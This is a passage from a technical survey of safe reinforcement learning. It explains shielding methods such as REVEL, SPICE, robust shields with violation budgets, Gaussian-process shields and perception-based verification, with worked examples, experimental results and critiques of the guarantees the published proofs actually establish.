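The guarantee required a great deal of computing time. On eight of the ten problems, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time computing shields. The other two, the pendulum and cruise control, have simple specifications, and their shields took two minutes or less. Training on the two-dimensional noisy road took more than seven hours, of which 16 minutes went to the network. The meta-review of Anderson and colleagues' paper, which recommended a borderline acceptance, lists computing time as the reviewers' main remaining concern.

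Anderson and colleagues avoid verifying networks because the leading verifiers of 2020 failed to verify any network from their benchmarks within half an hour. Yet on seven of the ten problems, computing a single new shield also took more than half an hour on average. Their method, REVEL, saves time mainly because it computes only five shields per run, while the network changes far more often.

Verifiers have become faster since then. CLIPPER took half a second on its cruise control benchmark. At that speed, checking 10,000 updates would take about 83 minutes, less than REVEL spent on its shields in most of these problems. This comparison is rough because the systems and specifications differ. A network that failed its check would also still need something to replace it.

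### What the experiments guarantee

Anderson and colleagues built the worst-case model for each problem by hand from the physics of the system. To make verification feasible, they replaced curved functions such as sine with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. This is sound, but it requires a person who knows the equations and can bound the error. The model also stays fixed during training, so the learner can't relax its shield even if the real disturbances turn out to be much smaller than assumed.

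The experiments also use a weaker guarantee than the definition of Safe(π), which covers unlimited time. In each benchmark, the policy is only guaranteed not to violate the specification within a fixed number of steps T, starting from any state in φ. This covers all of training if T is at least as long as a training run, which lasted at most 100 or 200 steps in these experiments. A controller that runs for more than T steps would need a further proof.

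The bound may be less restrictive than it looks. Suppose φ is the set of states from which the shield stays safe for T steps. Each time the policy accepts one of the network's actions, the system lands in φ and the count of T steps restarts. The guarantee then runs out only if the shield is in control for T steps in a row.

### Training the program directly

REVEL's final policy needs its shield for as long as it operates. The alternative is to learn a policy that is itself a program, so that the proof applies to it directly. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* does this with a system called Marvel, which verifies a controller together with its environment during training. Marvel uses gradient descent to reduce the amount by which an over-approximation of their joint behavior violates the specification.

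VESPA, a method by König and colleagues, repairs decision trees that have failed verification. It computes the reachable set step by step until part of it becomes unsafe. It then traces that part back to earlier states from which the system can still recover, and starts half of the further training runs there. These states can be so rare that ordinary training might never visit them.

König and colleagues compared VESPA with the same loop without the counterexamples. One task was to drive an underpowered car out of a valley within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the original trees could be proved to do this. VESPA produced a provably successful tree in 53 of 60 runs, and the loop without counterexamples did so in 46. So most of the benefit came from further training and repeated verification, and the counterexamples added a smaller improvement.

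On the cart-pole task, VESPA raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 without counterexamples. The verifier did not prove any tree safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, perhaps because the extra training runs ended at step 200 while the score covers 500 steps.

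A tree that passes verification needs no shield afterwards. But the trees that VESPA tries before finding one may be unsafe, so VESPA suits training in a simulator rather than on a real machine. Its proofs also assume that the environment is deterministic, while REVEL's worst-case model allows disturbances.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) addresses the case where a policy that is safe on one task has to learn another. It provides a certificate in the policy's parameter space that guarantees safety on the original task before the update, instead of checking it afterwards. This resembles REVEL's box of controllers, but safety here depends on a function that labels state-action pairs as unsafe.

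### Shields that change with the data

Much of the later work on improving shields drops the assumption that the environment is known. *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023) describes three methods, each more widely applicable than the last but with weaker guarantees. REVEL gives worst-case guarantees but needs a model of the environment in advance. Its successor, SPICE, learns the model during training and aims for safety with high probability. The third method handles more complex environments by relying on neural networks for safety as well, which further weakens the guarantee.

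Two methods improve the shield while the policy learns, but neither guarantees safety throughout training in all cases. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and uses it as the shield. It guarantees safety from the start of training only in a mode that assumes full knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continuously from new data. To collect that data, the learner sometimes has to take actions that the current shield blocks, which can put safety at risk.

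## What can be proved when the environment model is learned from data?

Most of the shields described so far relied on an environment model written before learning began. For many systems, nobody knows the equations well enough to write one, so engineers must estimate the model from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

### From certainty to confidence

Data alone can't establish a worst-case model. Suppose a record of 1,000 steps shows the cart that no gust ever pushed by more than 0.1. If a gust of 0.5 comes once in 10,000 steps on average, nine out of ten such records won't contain one. A proof based on the record therefore carries two numbers:

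- the violation probability, which is the chance that a run enters the unsafe set, given the randomness of gusts and other disturbances during the run;
- the confidence, which is the chance that the data were representative enough for the bound on the violation probability to hold.

For example, a guarantee might state with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs violate the specification. If a hundred teams each collect their own data and build their own shield, about 95 or more of them can expect a shield that meets the 5% limit. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the other shields fail, so they might fail in every run. A team with unrepresentative data can't lower its violation rate by running the robot for longer, because every run uses the same faulty model.

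Adding the two numbers gives a valid bound of 10% on the chance that a new team's first run ends in a violation. But the total could be the same whether a hundred robots each fail occasionally or a few always fail.

### Working backwards from a speed limit

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, explain how SPICE, REVEL's successor, works. It repeats three steps:

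1. Run the shielded policy in the real environment and record the transitions.
2. Fit a model M that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Train the network on runs simulated in M.

In the experiments, each round had 10 real episodes and 70 simulated ones. The network can make mistakes freely in the simulated episodes, so only the real ones need a shield.

The shield uses M to look H steps ahead. M may be too complicated to reason about directly, so the shield first replaces it with a linear approximation around the current state x and the proposed action u:

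x′ = Ax + Bu + c + Δ.

Each entry of the error term Δ lies between −ε and ε. This term has to cover both the curvature that the linear formula leaves out and the difference between M and the real system.

Next, the shield computes a weakest precondition, which in program verification is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. For example, if a program returns x + 1, the weakest precondition for a positive output is x > −1. The shield treats the linear model as the program and works backwards from the last step to the present.

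One of the paper's examples is a car whose speed v must not exceed 1. At each step, the acceleration a and a disturbance e of at most 0.01 change the speed to v′ = v + 0.1a + e. The car is moving at 0.9 and the shield looks two steps ahead.

- The limit at the second step requires v₁ + 0.1a₁ + e₁ ≤ 1. Replacing v₁ with 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + e₀ and setting both disturbances to 0.01 gives 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1, or a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8.
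- The limit at the first step requires 0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1, or a₀ ≤ 0.9.

Finally, the shield finds the permitted first action closest to the network's proposal. This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it quickly. If the network proposes a₀ = 1, the answer is 0.9, with a₁ at most −0.1 so that the car brakes slightly afterwards. (The paper gives 0.8, which would be correct only if the car couldn't brake, and Anderson repeats that figure in the later thesis.) The car carries out only the first action, and at the next step the shield repeats the calculation with the actual speed.

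Obstacles complicate this because they make the safe region nonconvex. For example, a robot may have to satisfy x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1 at every step, where each inequality defines one convex piece of the safe region. With four such pieces and a horizon of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to choose a piece for each step. SPICE considers only plans that stay in a single piece throughout, which leaves four quadratic programs. This rejects some safe plans, but the robot can still change pieces where they overlap, because a plan that starts where both x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1 hold can use either piece.

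### What the SPICE theorem guarantees

Let δ_M be the largest chance, for any state and action, that the real next state differs from M's prediction by more than ε. Anderson and colleagues prove that the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ_M)ⁱ, for i up to the horizon. The proof requires that the linear formula be a sound approximation of M and that the shield be able to find a safe plan at every step.

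With δ_M = 1% and a horizon of five steps, the guarantee is 95.1%. Over 200 steps, the same calculation would give only 13%, even if the shield kept finding plans. The paper's formula for how accurate the model must be is wrong. For a 5% limit on violations over five steps, it would allow δ_M to be 98%, whereas the theorem requires about 1%.

The theorem bounds the violation probability but gives no confidence level for that bound. It assumes that the learned model has an error rate of δ_M instead of deriving that rate from the number of recorded transitions. The assumption also has to hold for every state and action, including those the learner has never tried.

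A second theorem gives a regret bound similar to REVEL's, with extra terms for the model's error and for the difference between the policy that gathered the data and the policy being trained. It also requires the policies to form a vector space of bounded size, which is contradictory for the reason given earlier.

### Violations during training

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE in 2022 on the ten benchmarks used for REVEL, with a horizon of five steps. They compared it with CPO and with CSC-MBPO, which trains the same way as SPICE but shields the learner with a neural network that predicts the long-term safety of each action. They wrote CSC-MBPO themselves because the original code for that kind of shield wasn't available. The table shows the number of violations during training.

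| Benchmark | SPICE | CPO | CSC-MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 286 | 684 | 137 |
| Car racing | 1,169 | 2,047 | 1,047 |
| Mountain car | 6 | 2,374 | 2,389 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 31 | 286 | 37 |
| Obstacle | 2 | 708 | 124 |
| Obstacle2 | 1,861 | 5,592 | 1,773 |
| Pendulum | 1,211 | 1,933 | 2,610 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, 2D | 41 | 103 | 64 |

SPICE had fewer violations than CPO on eight benchmarks, and neither had any on the other two. The paper reports an average reduction of 89% compared with CPO and 73% compared with CSC-MBPO, using the geometric mean of the ratios. Without the mountain car and the first obstacle task, the second figure falls to 8%. SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO on three benchmarks.

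The rewards appear only as curves. SPICE's rewards are close to CPO's in most cases and about the same as CSC-MBPO's, so the shield reduced performance only slightly. But SPICE still had more than a thousand violations on each of three benchmarks, so it can't replace a worst-case proof for a machine that a single crash would destroy.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the three worse results to the linear approximation, which can be inaccurate, and to the short horizon, which can miss dangers further ahead. They also varied the horizon and found that looking only one step ahead usually gave poor safety. In the obstacle example, for instance, the robot's acceleration changes its velocity at the next step but its position only at the step after that, so a one-step check can't tell a safe acceleration from one that leads to a collision.

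On several benchmarks, long horizons also led to more violations, because the error term accumulates with each step. Suppose the car must keep its speed between 0.9 and 1. Over six steps, the disturbances can shift the speed by 0.06 in either direction, and this range of 0.12 is wider than the permitted 0.1. No sequence of accelerations chosen in advance can satisfy the shield, although a driver who corrected the speed at every step could easily stay within the limits. If SPICE finds no plan, it uses a simple backup controller that can't always keep the system safe.

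### Shields with a violation budget

SPICE's theorem assumes that the model is accurate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the model's accuracy from the number of samples, for systems whose safety depends on a finite number of states.

Researchers first try each action many times in each state and count where it leads. A standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns each count into a range of probabilities. For example, if 30 out of 200 trials end in a certain state, the 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.21. All the intervals have to be right at once, so each needs a much higher confidence level than the overall one. With 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have at most a 0.005% chance of error, which makes the intervals wider.

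Counting observed transitions can't show that a transition is impossible. If a transition never occurs in 200 trials, the 95% interval still allows it a probability of up to 1.8%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known, or that the probability of every possible transition is at least some known positive number.

The intervals define a robust Markov decision process, which has a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action. The shield must keep the violation probability below a limit p even if an adversary picks the worst probabilities from these sets at every step.

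To do this, the shield keeps a violation budget, the amount of risk that the rest of the run may still carry. The budget starts at p. When the learner chooses an action, it also assigns a new budget to each state that might come next. The choice must meet two conditions:

1. each new budget must be at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from that state in the worst case;
2. the expected new budget, under the worst probabilities in the set, must not exceed the current one.

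Suppose the current budget is 0.05. An action leads to a risky state with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise to a fairly safe one. The learner assigns budgets of 0.2 to the risky state and 0.01 to the other. In the worst case the risky state has probability 0.2, so the expected budget is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.048.

This is below 0.05, so the shield permits the action.

If the lowest achievable risks were 0.25 in the risky state and 0.01 in the other, the expected budget would be at least 0.058, and the shield wouldn't let the learner take the action every time. It could still let the learner choose at random between this action and an alternative. If the alternative needs a budget of only 0.01, the learner may take the riskier action with probability up to 5/6, because 5/6 × 0.058 + 1/6 × 0.01 = 0.05.

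A shield built on a point estimate could allow too much risk here. If it uses the midpoint, 0.15, as the probability of the risky state, the expected risk is 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.046, and the shield permits the action every time. But if the true probability is 0.2, the risk is 0.058, which exceeds the limit.

### Soundness and optimality

The shield is sound, meaning that every policy it permits keeps the violation probability at or below p for every model in the set. The proof uses the earlier supermartingale argument. The budget starts at p, its expected value never rises, and it must equal 1 once a violation has occurred, so the bound holds for unlimited time. If the set contains the true probabilities, the bound also holds in the real system, so it holds there with the same 95% confidence as the intervals.

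For every policy that is safe under all models in the set, the shield permits one whose expected reward is almost as high. If the shield uses the exact lowest achievable risks instead of upper bounds on them, no expected reward is lost.

This is consistent with the result by Heck and colleagues that some systems have no shield that both enforces a limit and permits every policy that meets it. In their example, a coin toss sends the system left or right, each side has one harmful action, and the limit is 50%. Here, the learner must also assign its budgets before the coin lands. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, since both have an expected value of 0.5, but it can't assign 1 to both. The shield can therefore permit each safe policy without permitting the one that always takes the harmful action.

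Optimality in the real system depends on how much data there is, because too little data leaves wide intervals, which rule out policies that are in fact safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the lost reward and show that it shrinks as the intervals narrow. However, the bound can be very loose. One version contains the expected time until a run either fails or becomes permanently safe, which the paper conservatively estimates at 10¹¹ steps for ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1.

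### Robust shields and point estimates in practice

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on two versions each of three tasks: media streaming, a grid world with coloured bombs, and the video game Pac-Man. One shield used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two were robust shields, only one of which was given the set of possible transitions in advance. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action, and set the overall confidence to 95%.

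Both robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. With few samples, they sometimes couldn't be built because the intervals were so wide that no policy met that level in the worst case. The shield based on point estimates could be built with any number of samples and often earned high rewards, but it frequently missed the safety level with small and moderate samples. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of the shield built with the true probabilities.

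The measured safety levels are weaker evidence than the theorem. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes would complete all 15 safely almost half the time. The failures of point estimates are more informative, because they show that ignoring a learned model's uncertainty has practical consequences.

### Gaussian processes

Counting transitions doesn't work when positions and speeds vary continuously, since the system may never visit exactly the same state twice. A Gaussian process avoids this problem by assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs. For each state and action, it returns a normal distribution over the next state. This distribution is narrow near recorded data and wide far from it. A formula called the kernel determines how quickly the uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

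*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) combines such a model with model predictive shielding, which lets the network act only if a backup policy could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Each predicted state is a distribution, so the shield computes an ellipsoid that contains nearly all of its probability. The network's action is allowed only if every ellipsoid over the next N steps lies in the safe set and the last one lies in an invariant set of the backup policy.

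Suppose the cart's shield allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step, which corresponds to 3.72 standard deviations for a single limit. The track ends at 1.5 and the predicted position is 1.2. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the cart could reach 1.39, which is acceptable. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it could reach 1.57, so the shield rejects the action. The shield may permit the same action after the learner has collected more data nearby. Checking the same risk by simulation at 99% confidence would take about 46,000 runs for every action.

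Adding up the risks of the individual steps gives a bound ε on the probability of a violation. At 1 in 10,000 per step, the bound for a run of 200 steps is 2%. It holds with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the model's stated uncertainty is too small. Goodall reports values of ε between 1% and 10% for the ten test tasks but no value for δ, so the confidence is missing here too.

The proof also wrongly assumes that an ellipsoid extending 3.72 standard deviations contains 99.99% of the distribution. That figure applies only to a single one-sided limit. With four state variables, as in the cart-pole task, the ellipsoid contains 99.2%. Enlarging it to 4.85 standard deviations would restore the 99.99%, but would also cause more interventions. The proof would also have to add up the risks of the N predicted steps in each check.

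### What the prior has to get right

The confidence also depends on assumptions about the system that the data can't fully test. The kernel used here describes very smooth functions. If the cart's track has a narrow patch of ice between two places where the learner has recorded data, the model will predict ordinary friction there with little uncertainty. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that the true dynamics are about as smooth as the kernel implies, with a known limit on how much they can vary.

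Another assumption is that the predictions remain approximately normally distributed over many steps. Goodall tested this with 5,000 samples per step. The predictions passed for most of the listed steps on the cart-pole and mountain car tasks, but on the first obstacle task they failed at 13 of 21 steps, including all of the last nine. The deviations are small, and the tests detect them because there are so many samples. However, meeting a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 depends on the far tail of the distribution, where even a small deviation can change the risk considerably.

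At the end of training, the shielded policies were safe in every measured run on all ten tasks. On seven of them, they matched or exceeded the average reward of every other method that was always safe, although two of the seven were ties and some differences were well within the margin of error. Two of the competing methods were given the exact dynamics and ran without noise. The shielded policies committed safety violations earlier in training because the model's uncertainty estimates were not yet reliable.

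The hardest task, a simulated hopping robot with 11 observed variables, shows the limits of the approach. The shield intervened at every step, so the network never controlled the robot. The backup policy kept the robot upright and collected the full reward for doing so.

### Proofs that exploration finds a good policy

A different body of theory concerns whether a learner will find a good policy at all. Later work followed the approach of two algorithms from 2002, E³ (by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh) and R-max (by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz). Both apply to models with finitely many states and actions.

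R-max counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has tried a state-action pair m times, it treats the pair as "unknown" and models it as leading to the highest possible reward forever. It then follows the best policy for this optimistic model. That policy either earns nearly the best possible reward or soon reaches an unknown pair and adds to its count. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the second case can happen at most 4,000m times.

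E³ reaches a similar result by choosing explicitly between two plans. One maximizes reward in the part of the environment the learner already knows, and the other leaves that part as quickly as possible. If the known part doesn't contain a nearly optimal policy, the learner can leave it reasonably fast.

These are PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantees. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy is within ε of the best one on all but a limited number of steps, and that number grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, 1/ε and 1/δ. Neither ε nor δ limits the chance of a violation, because ε measures lost reward and δ bounds the chance that the guarantee fails.

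R-max can try dangerous actions repeatedly because it assumes that untried actions are excellent. In the small water tank, shutting the valve at level 1 drains the tank, and R-max may do this m times before it changes its estimate. Some versions of the guarantee also compare the learner only with the best policy from its current state. A learner that has wrecked its robot then meets the standard trivially, because no policy could do better from there.

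The guarantees don't extend to neural policies trained by gradient descent. They depend on counting visits to each state and computing a nearly optimal policy for the current model. A fine grid over several continuous variables has far too many states for that. For a small finite model, one could combine R-max with a shield computed from a known worst-case model. The learner would then explore only permitted actions and find nearly the best policy the shield allows.

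### Where the first data come from

Before any data are collected, there is no learned model to verify an action against. Without other knowledge, no first action can be proved safe, because every action causes a crash in some possible environment. Each method therefore has to assume something or accept some risk at the start.

| Method | Supplied in advance | Source of the first data |
|---|---|---|
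| SPICE | The unsafe set | An untrained policy acting without a shield |
| Robust shields | A simulator, and some knowledge of which transitions are possible | The simulator, which tries every action in every state |
| Gaussian-process shield | A backup policy, its invariant set and the form of the kernel | Random experience, then shielded runs with an unreliable model |
| R-max | The states, the actions and the highest reward | The learner, which may try any action |

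SPICE's guarantee explicitly excludes the first policy. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting from a cautious model and refining it, which they leave to future work. The cart shows how this might work. With the backup policy −0.5x, the interval |x| ≤ 1 is invariant for disturbances of up to 0.5. If the designer is certain that no gust exceeds 0.5, a shield at x = 0.8 can permit actions from −1.3 to −0.3 from the first step. Once the data support a limit of 0.1, the shield can permit actions from −1.7 to 0.1. The learner then has more freedom, but the guarantee holds only at some confidence level rather than with certainty.

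Another option is to keep the learned model out of the safety argument. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, assume they are given a safety controller and a list of all possible transitions. When the learner's policy might become unsafe within the next few steps, their shield simulates several alternatives in a separate model, which may be learned, and estimates which safe action will earn the most reward. Every action must still pass a check against the list, so errors in the learned model can reduce the reward but can't cause a safety violation. The guarantee is again worst-case, and it depends on the list being complete.

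Collecting the first data in a simulator avoids the danger of collecting it in the real environment, but the confidence level then describes only how well the learned model matches the simulator. If the simulated floor is less slippery than the real one, extra samples narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities.

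## What can be proved when the policy depends on learned perception?

Most of the proofs so far assumed that the controller receives the state directly, as numbers such as the cart's position, the tank's level or the distance to a wall. A car with a camera has to work out such numbers from images, usually with a neural network. The rule "keep 5 metres from pedestrians" is easy to write as a formula about positions, but the network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula for which images show a pedestrian. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same point about stop signs. A definition in pixels would have to cover every position, shape and orientation of a sign, and anyone who had one could use it as the detector instead of training one.

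Ordinary network verification can prove that no small change to a given image alters the output, but it doesn't close this gap because a person has to label that image first. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes an explicit interface, where the perception network outputs objects and positions and all later reasoning uses those. A proof can then start at the interface, but it needs some assumption about the perception network's outputs.

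| Approach | What the proof establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a limit on the perception error | No violation while every error stays within the limit | The limit holds for every image the system receives |
| Use a second network in the specification | The controller reacts correctly whenever the second network detects the object | The second network detects the object whenever it is there |
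| Bound the network and its logical rules together | No small change to a given image makes the rule improbable | The network's outputs for that image match what it shows |
| Estimate the error from samples | The chance of a violation is at most p | The samples come from the same conditions as later use |

### Assuming a limit on the error

The car in the model predictive shielding example covered 11 metres while accelerating for a second and then needed 14.4 metres to stop. Suppose a standing pedestrian replaces the wall, and the car's estimate of the distance is never wrong by more than 1 metre. To stop 5 metres short of the pedestrian, the car needs 30.4 metres in total. The estimate may be 1 metre too high, so a monitor should permit the acceleration only if the estimate is above 31.4 metres, and otherwise make the car brake.

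The safety proof is the same induction as before, applied to the true distance.

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to learners that receive images. Their system, VSRL, does the following at each step:

1. An object detector extracts the positions of the objects that matter for safety.
2. An action monitor, derived from a proof in differential dynamic logic, checks the learner's proposed action against these positions.
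3. If the action fails the check, VSRL picks a random action that passes.

The learner still receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards from objects that the detector doesn't locate. In one task, the learner has to collect X marks and avoid O marks, and the detector locates only the learner and the O marks. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector beforehand on synthetic images, which they made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background.

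They compared VSRL with PPO, the standard learning algorithm it builds on. The table gives medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X marks | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

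In the cleaning task, a learner that hits an obstacle creates new messes, which it can then collect for extra reward. The monitor prevented these collisions as well as others. The absence of collisions shows that the monitor works with an accurate detector, but these simple two-dimensional simulations provide little evidence of how often a detector on a real road would exceed its error limit.

The published theorem is also weaker than the induction above. It concludes that the positions *reported by the detector* are safe, and its proof doesn't use the error limit but assumes that reported positions change only in ways the model of the dynamics allows. A detector with an error of up to 1 metre could place a parked car at 20.5 metres in one image and 19.5 in the next, which a model with stationary parked cars rules out. An argument about true distances avoids this problem because each estimate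 must be accurate, but successive estimates don't have to follow the model.

The error limit can also vary with the situation. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component guarantees under given conditions, such as "in daylight, the distance error is at most 5%". This allows an error of 2 metres at a distance of 40 metres and 0.5 metres at a distance of 10 metres. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) explores how to learn such contracts for perception components.

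Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, calculate how much error a given controller can tolerate. They assume the error takes the worst value within its limits at every moment, and compute all the starting states from which it could cause a failure. In one case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates its sideways offset and heading from a camera on the wing. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, then widened the limits until the proof failed. The proof succeeded with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was no longer provably safe, but some controllers with different settings were.

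Their other case study, a rover that avoids obstacles in the dark, shows why they use a worst-case calculation. They simulated 10,000 runs from each starting state with random errors, and missed many of the unsafe states that the calculation found. The airship tests in random wind had the same weakness.

### Letting a second network define the object

Xie and colleagues use a trained network as part of the specification. Let f be the network that drives the car and g a second network trained only to recognise stop signs. The property is that for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate". It refers only to the inputs and outputs of the two networks, so a verifier can encode both networks and search for an image that violates it. Xie and colleagues built such a verifier with modest changes to Marabou.

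What a proof of this property is worth depends on g:

- if there is a sign and g detects it, f brakes;
- if there is a sign and g misses it, f may do anything;
- if g reports a sign where there is none, f brakes for no reason.

So f can ignore only signs that g misses. Suppose testers run g on 10,000 independent images of stop signs and it detects every one. With 95% confidence, g misses fewer than 0.03% of signs under those conditions, and the proof implies that f ignores no more than that. But the testers could have run f on the same images and reached the same conclusion without a proof. The proof is most useful when one g serves many controllers, or when people have tested g far more thoroughly than they could test each controller. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply networks like g.

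If f and g learned from the same data, they may miss the same faded signs, and the verifier would find no counterexample involving those signs. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture.

Specification networks can also exclude images that would never occur in practice. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually reproduces inputs unlike its training data badly. So a specification can require the correct output only for images that the autoencoder reproduces well. Counterexamples then tend to look like real data instead of random noise, to the extent that the autoencoder can distinguish the two.

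The experiments used very small networks, with 5 to 35 units in each hidden layer, and traffic sign images of 16 by 16 pixels. One property required that whenever g outputs "yes" for a certain class, f outputs that class. The verifier proved it for all the traffic sign networks. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Two other properties, one of which used an autoencoder, failed on both datasets. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution explains the successful proofs. However, the property would also hold for any f if g never output "yes". The verifier can rule this out by finding an image for which g outputs "yes".

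### Bounding the network and the logic together

Some neuro-symbolic systems treat a network's outputs as probabilities and use them to calculate how likely it is that a logical rule holds. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, give an example with two networks that receive the same dashcam image. One outputs the probability r that there is a red light and the probability c that there is a car in front. The other outputs the probability b that the car should brake instead of accelerating. The rule is to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The system satisfies it either by braking or by accelerating when the road is clear, so its probability is

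b + (1 − b)(1 − r)(1 − c).

With r = 0.6, c = 0.8 and b = 0.7, this is 0.724. (The general formula in the paper treats braking and accelerating as independent events, which would give only 0.497.)

A small change to the image can alter all three probabilities at once. Suppose a verifier shows that b stays between 0.6 and 0.8, r between 0.5 and 0.7, and c between 0.7 and 0.9. The resulting probability is lowest when b is lowest and r and c are highest, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612. This image is robust as Manginas and colleagues define it, because the probability stays above 0.5 for every change of the allowed size.

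With a more complicated rule, the worst combination may not be obvious. The rule's minimum probability always occurs when every input probability is at one of its two limits, but n probabilities have 2ⁿ such combinations. In a standard test where a system reads and adds handwritten digits, each image contributes ten probabilities, so four images give 40 probabilities and about 10¹² combinations. Even one combination can be hard to evaluate, because the rule's probability is a sum over every true-or-false assignment that satisfies it.

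Manginas and colleagues therefore compile the rule once into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications. They attach the circuit to the networks' outputs and apply interval propagation to the whole system as one large network. The resulting bounds are sound but can be loose. In the example, if the circuit treats the probability of accelerating as a separate input between 0.2 and 0.4, the lower bound falls from 0.612 to 0.606. They report that the method scales exponentially better than approaches based on exact solvers. They also used it to verify a safety property on a real driving dataset, with two six-layer convolutional networks.

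A car can run a red light even when the verification result is robust. Suppose the light is red, but the networks output r = c = 0.05 and b = 0.1. The rule's probability is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.912, and it may stay high for every small change to the image. The car would drive through the red light while the system counted the rule as satisfied, because the proof compares the networks' outputs with each other, not with what is actually on the road.

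### From one image to a hundred steps

Testing can establish an error limit that holds for most images, though it can't prove that a limit holds for every image. Conformal prediction finds such a limit without looking inside the network. For example, engineers could run a network on 999 images with known distances and use the largest error as the limit. If the next image comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it exceeds the limit is at most 1 in 1,000. Zheng and colleagues suggest writing such limits, which can vary with the system's state, into the contract between perception and symbolic reasoning.

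The 0.999 figure is an average over possible sets of calibration images. About one set in twenty gives a limit that covers less than 99.7% of new images. To claim 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, the engineers would need 2,995 images.

Suppose a proof shows that the car keeps its distance for 100 steps if every error stays within the limit. By the union bound, the chance that at least one error exceeds the limit is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The car therefore violates the rule in at most 10% of runs. This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one large error is 9.5%. It is lower if large errors cluster, for example when low sun causes errors throughout a run. The true violation rate may be far below 10%, because a single large error is often harmless, but the proof doesn't cover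 runs that contain one.

At ten images per second, 100 steps take ten seconds. An hour takes 36,000 steps, for which the union bound is 36, and this is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the chance of exceeding the limit below 1 in 1,000 for an hour, the engineers would need a chance of about 1 in 36 million per image, which would take about 36 million calibration images.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids the sum. The engineers could record 99 runs and use the largest error in any of them as the limit. A new run of the same kind then stays within the limit throughout with probability at least 99%. This limit will usually be higher, so the safety proof has to cover larger errors.

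### Proving some conditions and testing the rest

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses the union bound to combine proofs, tests and assumptions about different components. If two contracts hold with probabilities at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The confidence levels multiply if the evidence for one contract is independent of the evidence for the other.

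Their first case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres from the car in front. It estimates the distance by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. Vin and colleagues assume the manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. If two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the camera returns. This proves the estimate accurate in about 35% of the simulated scenes, so testing can concentrate on the other 65%.

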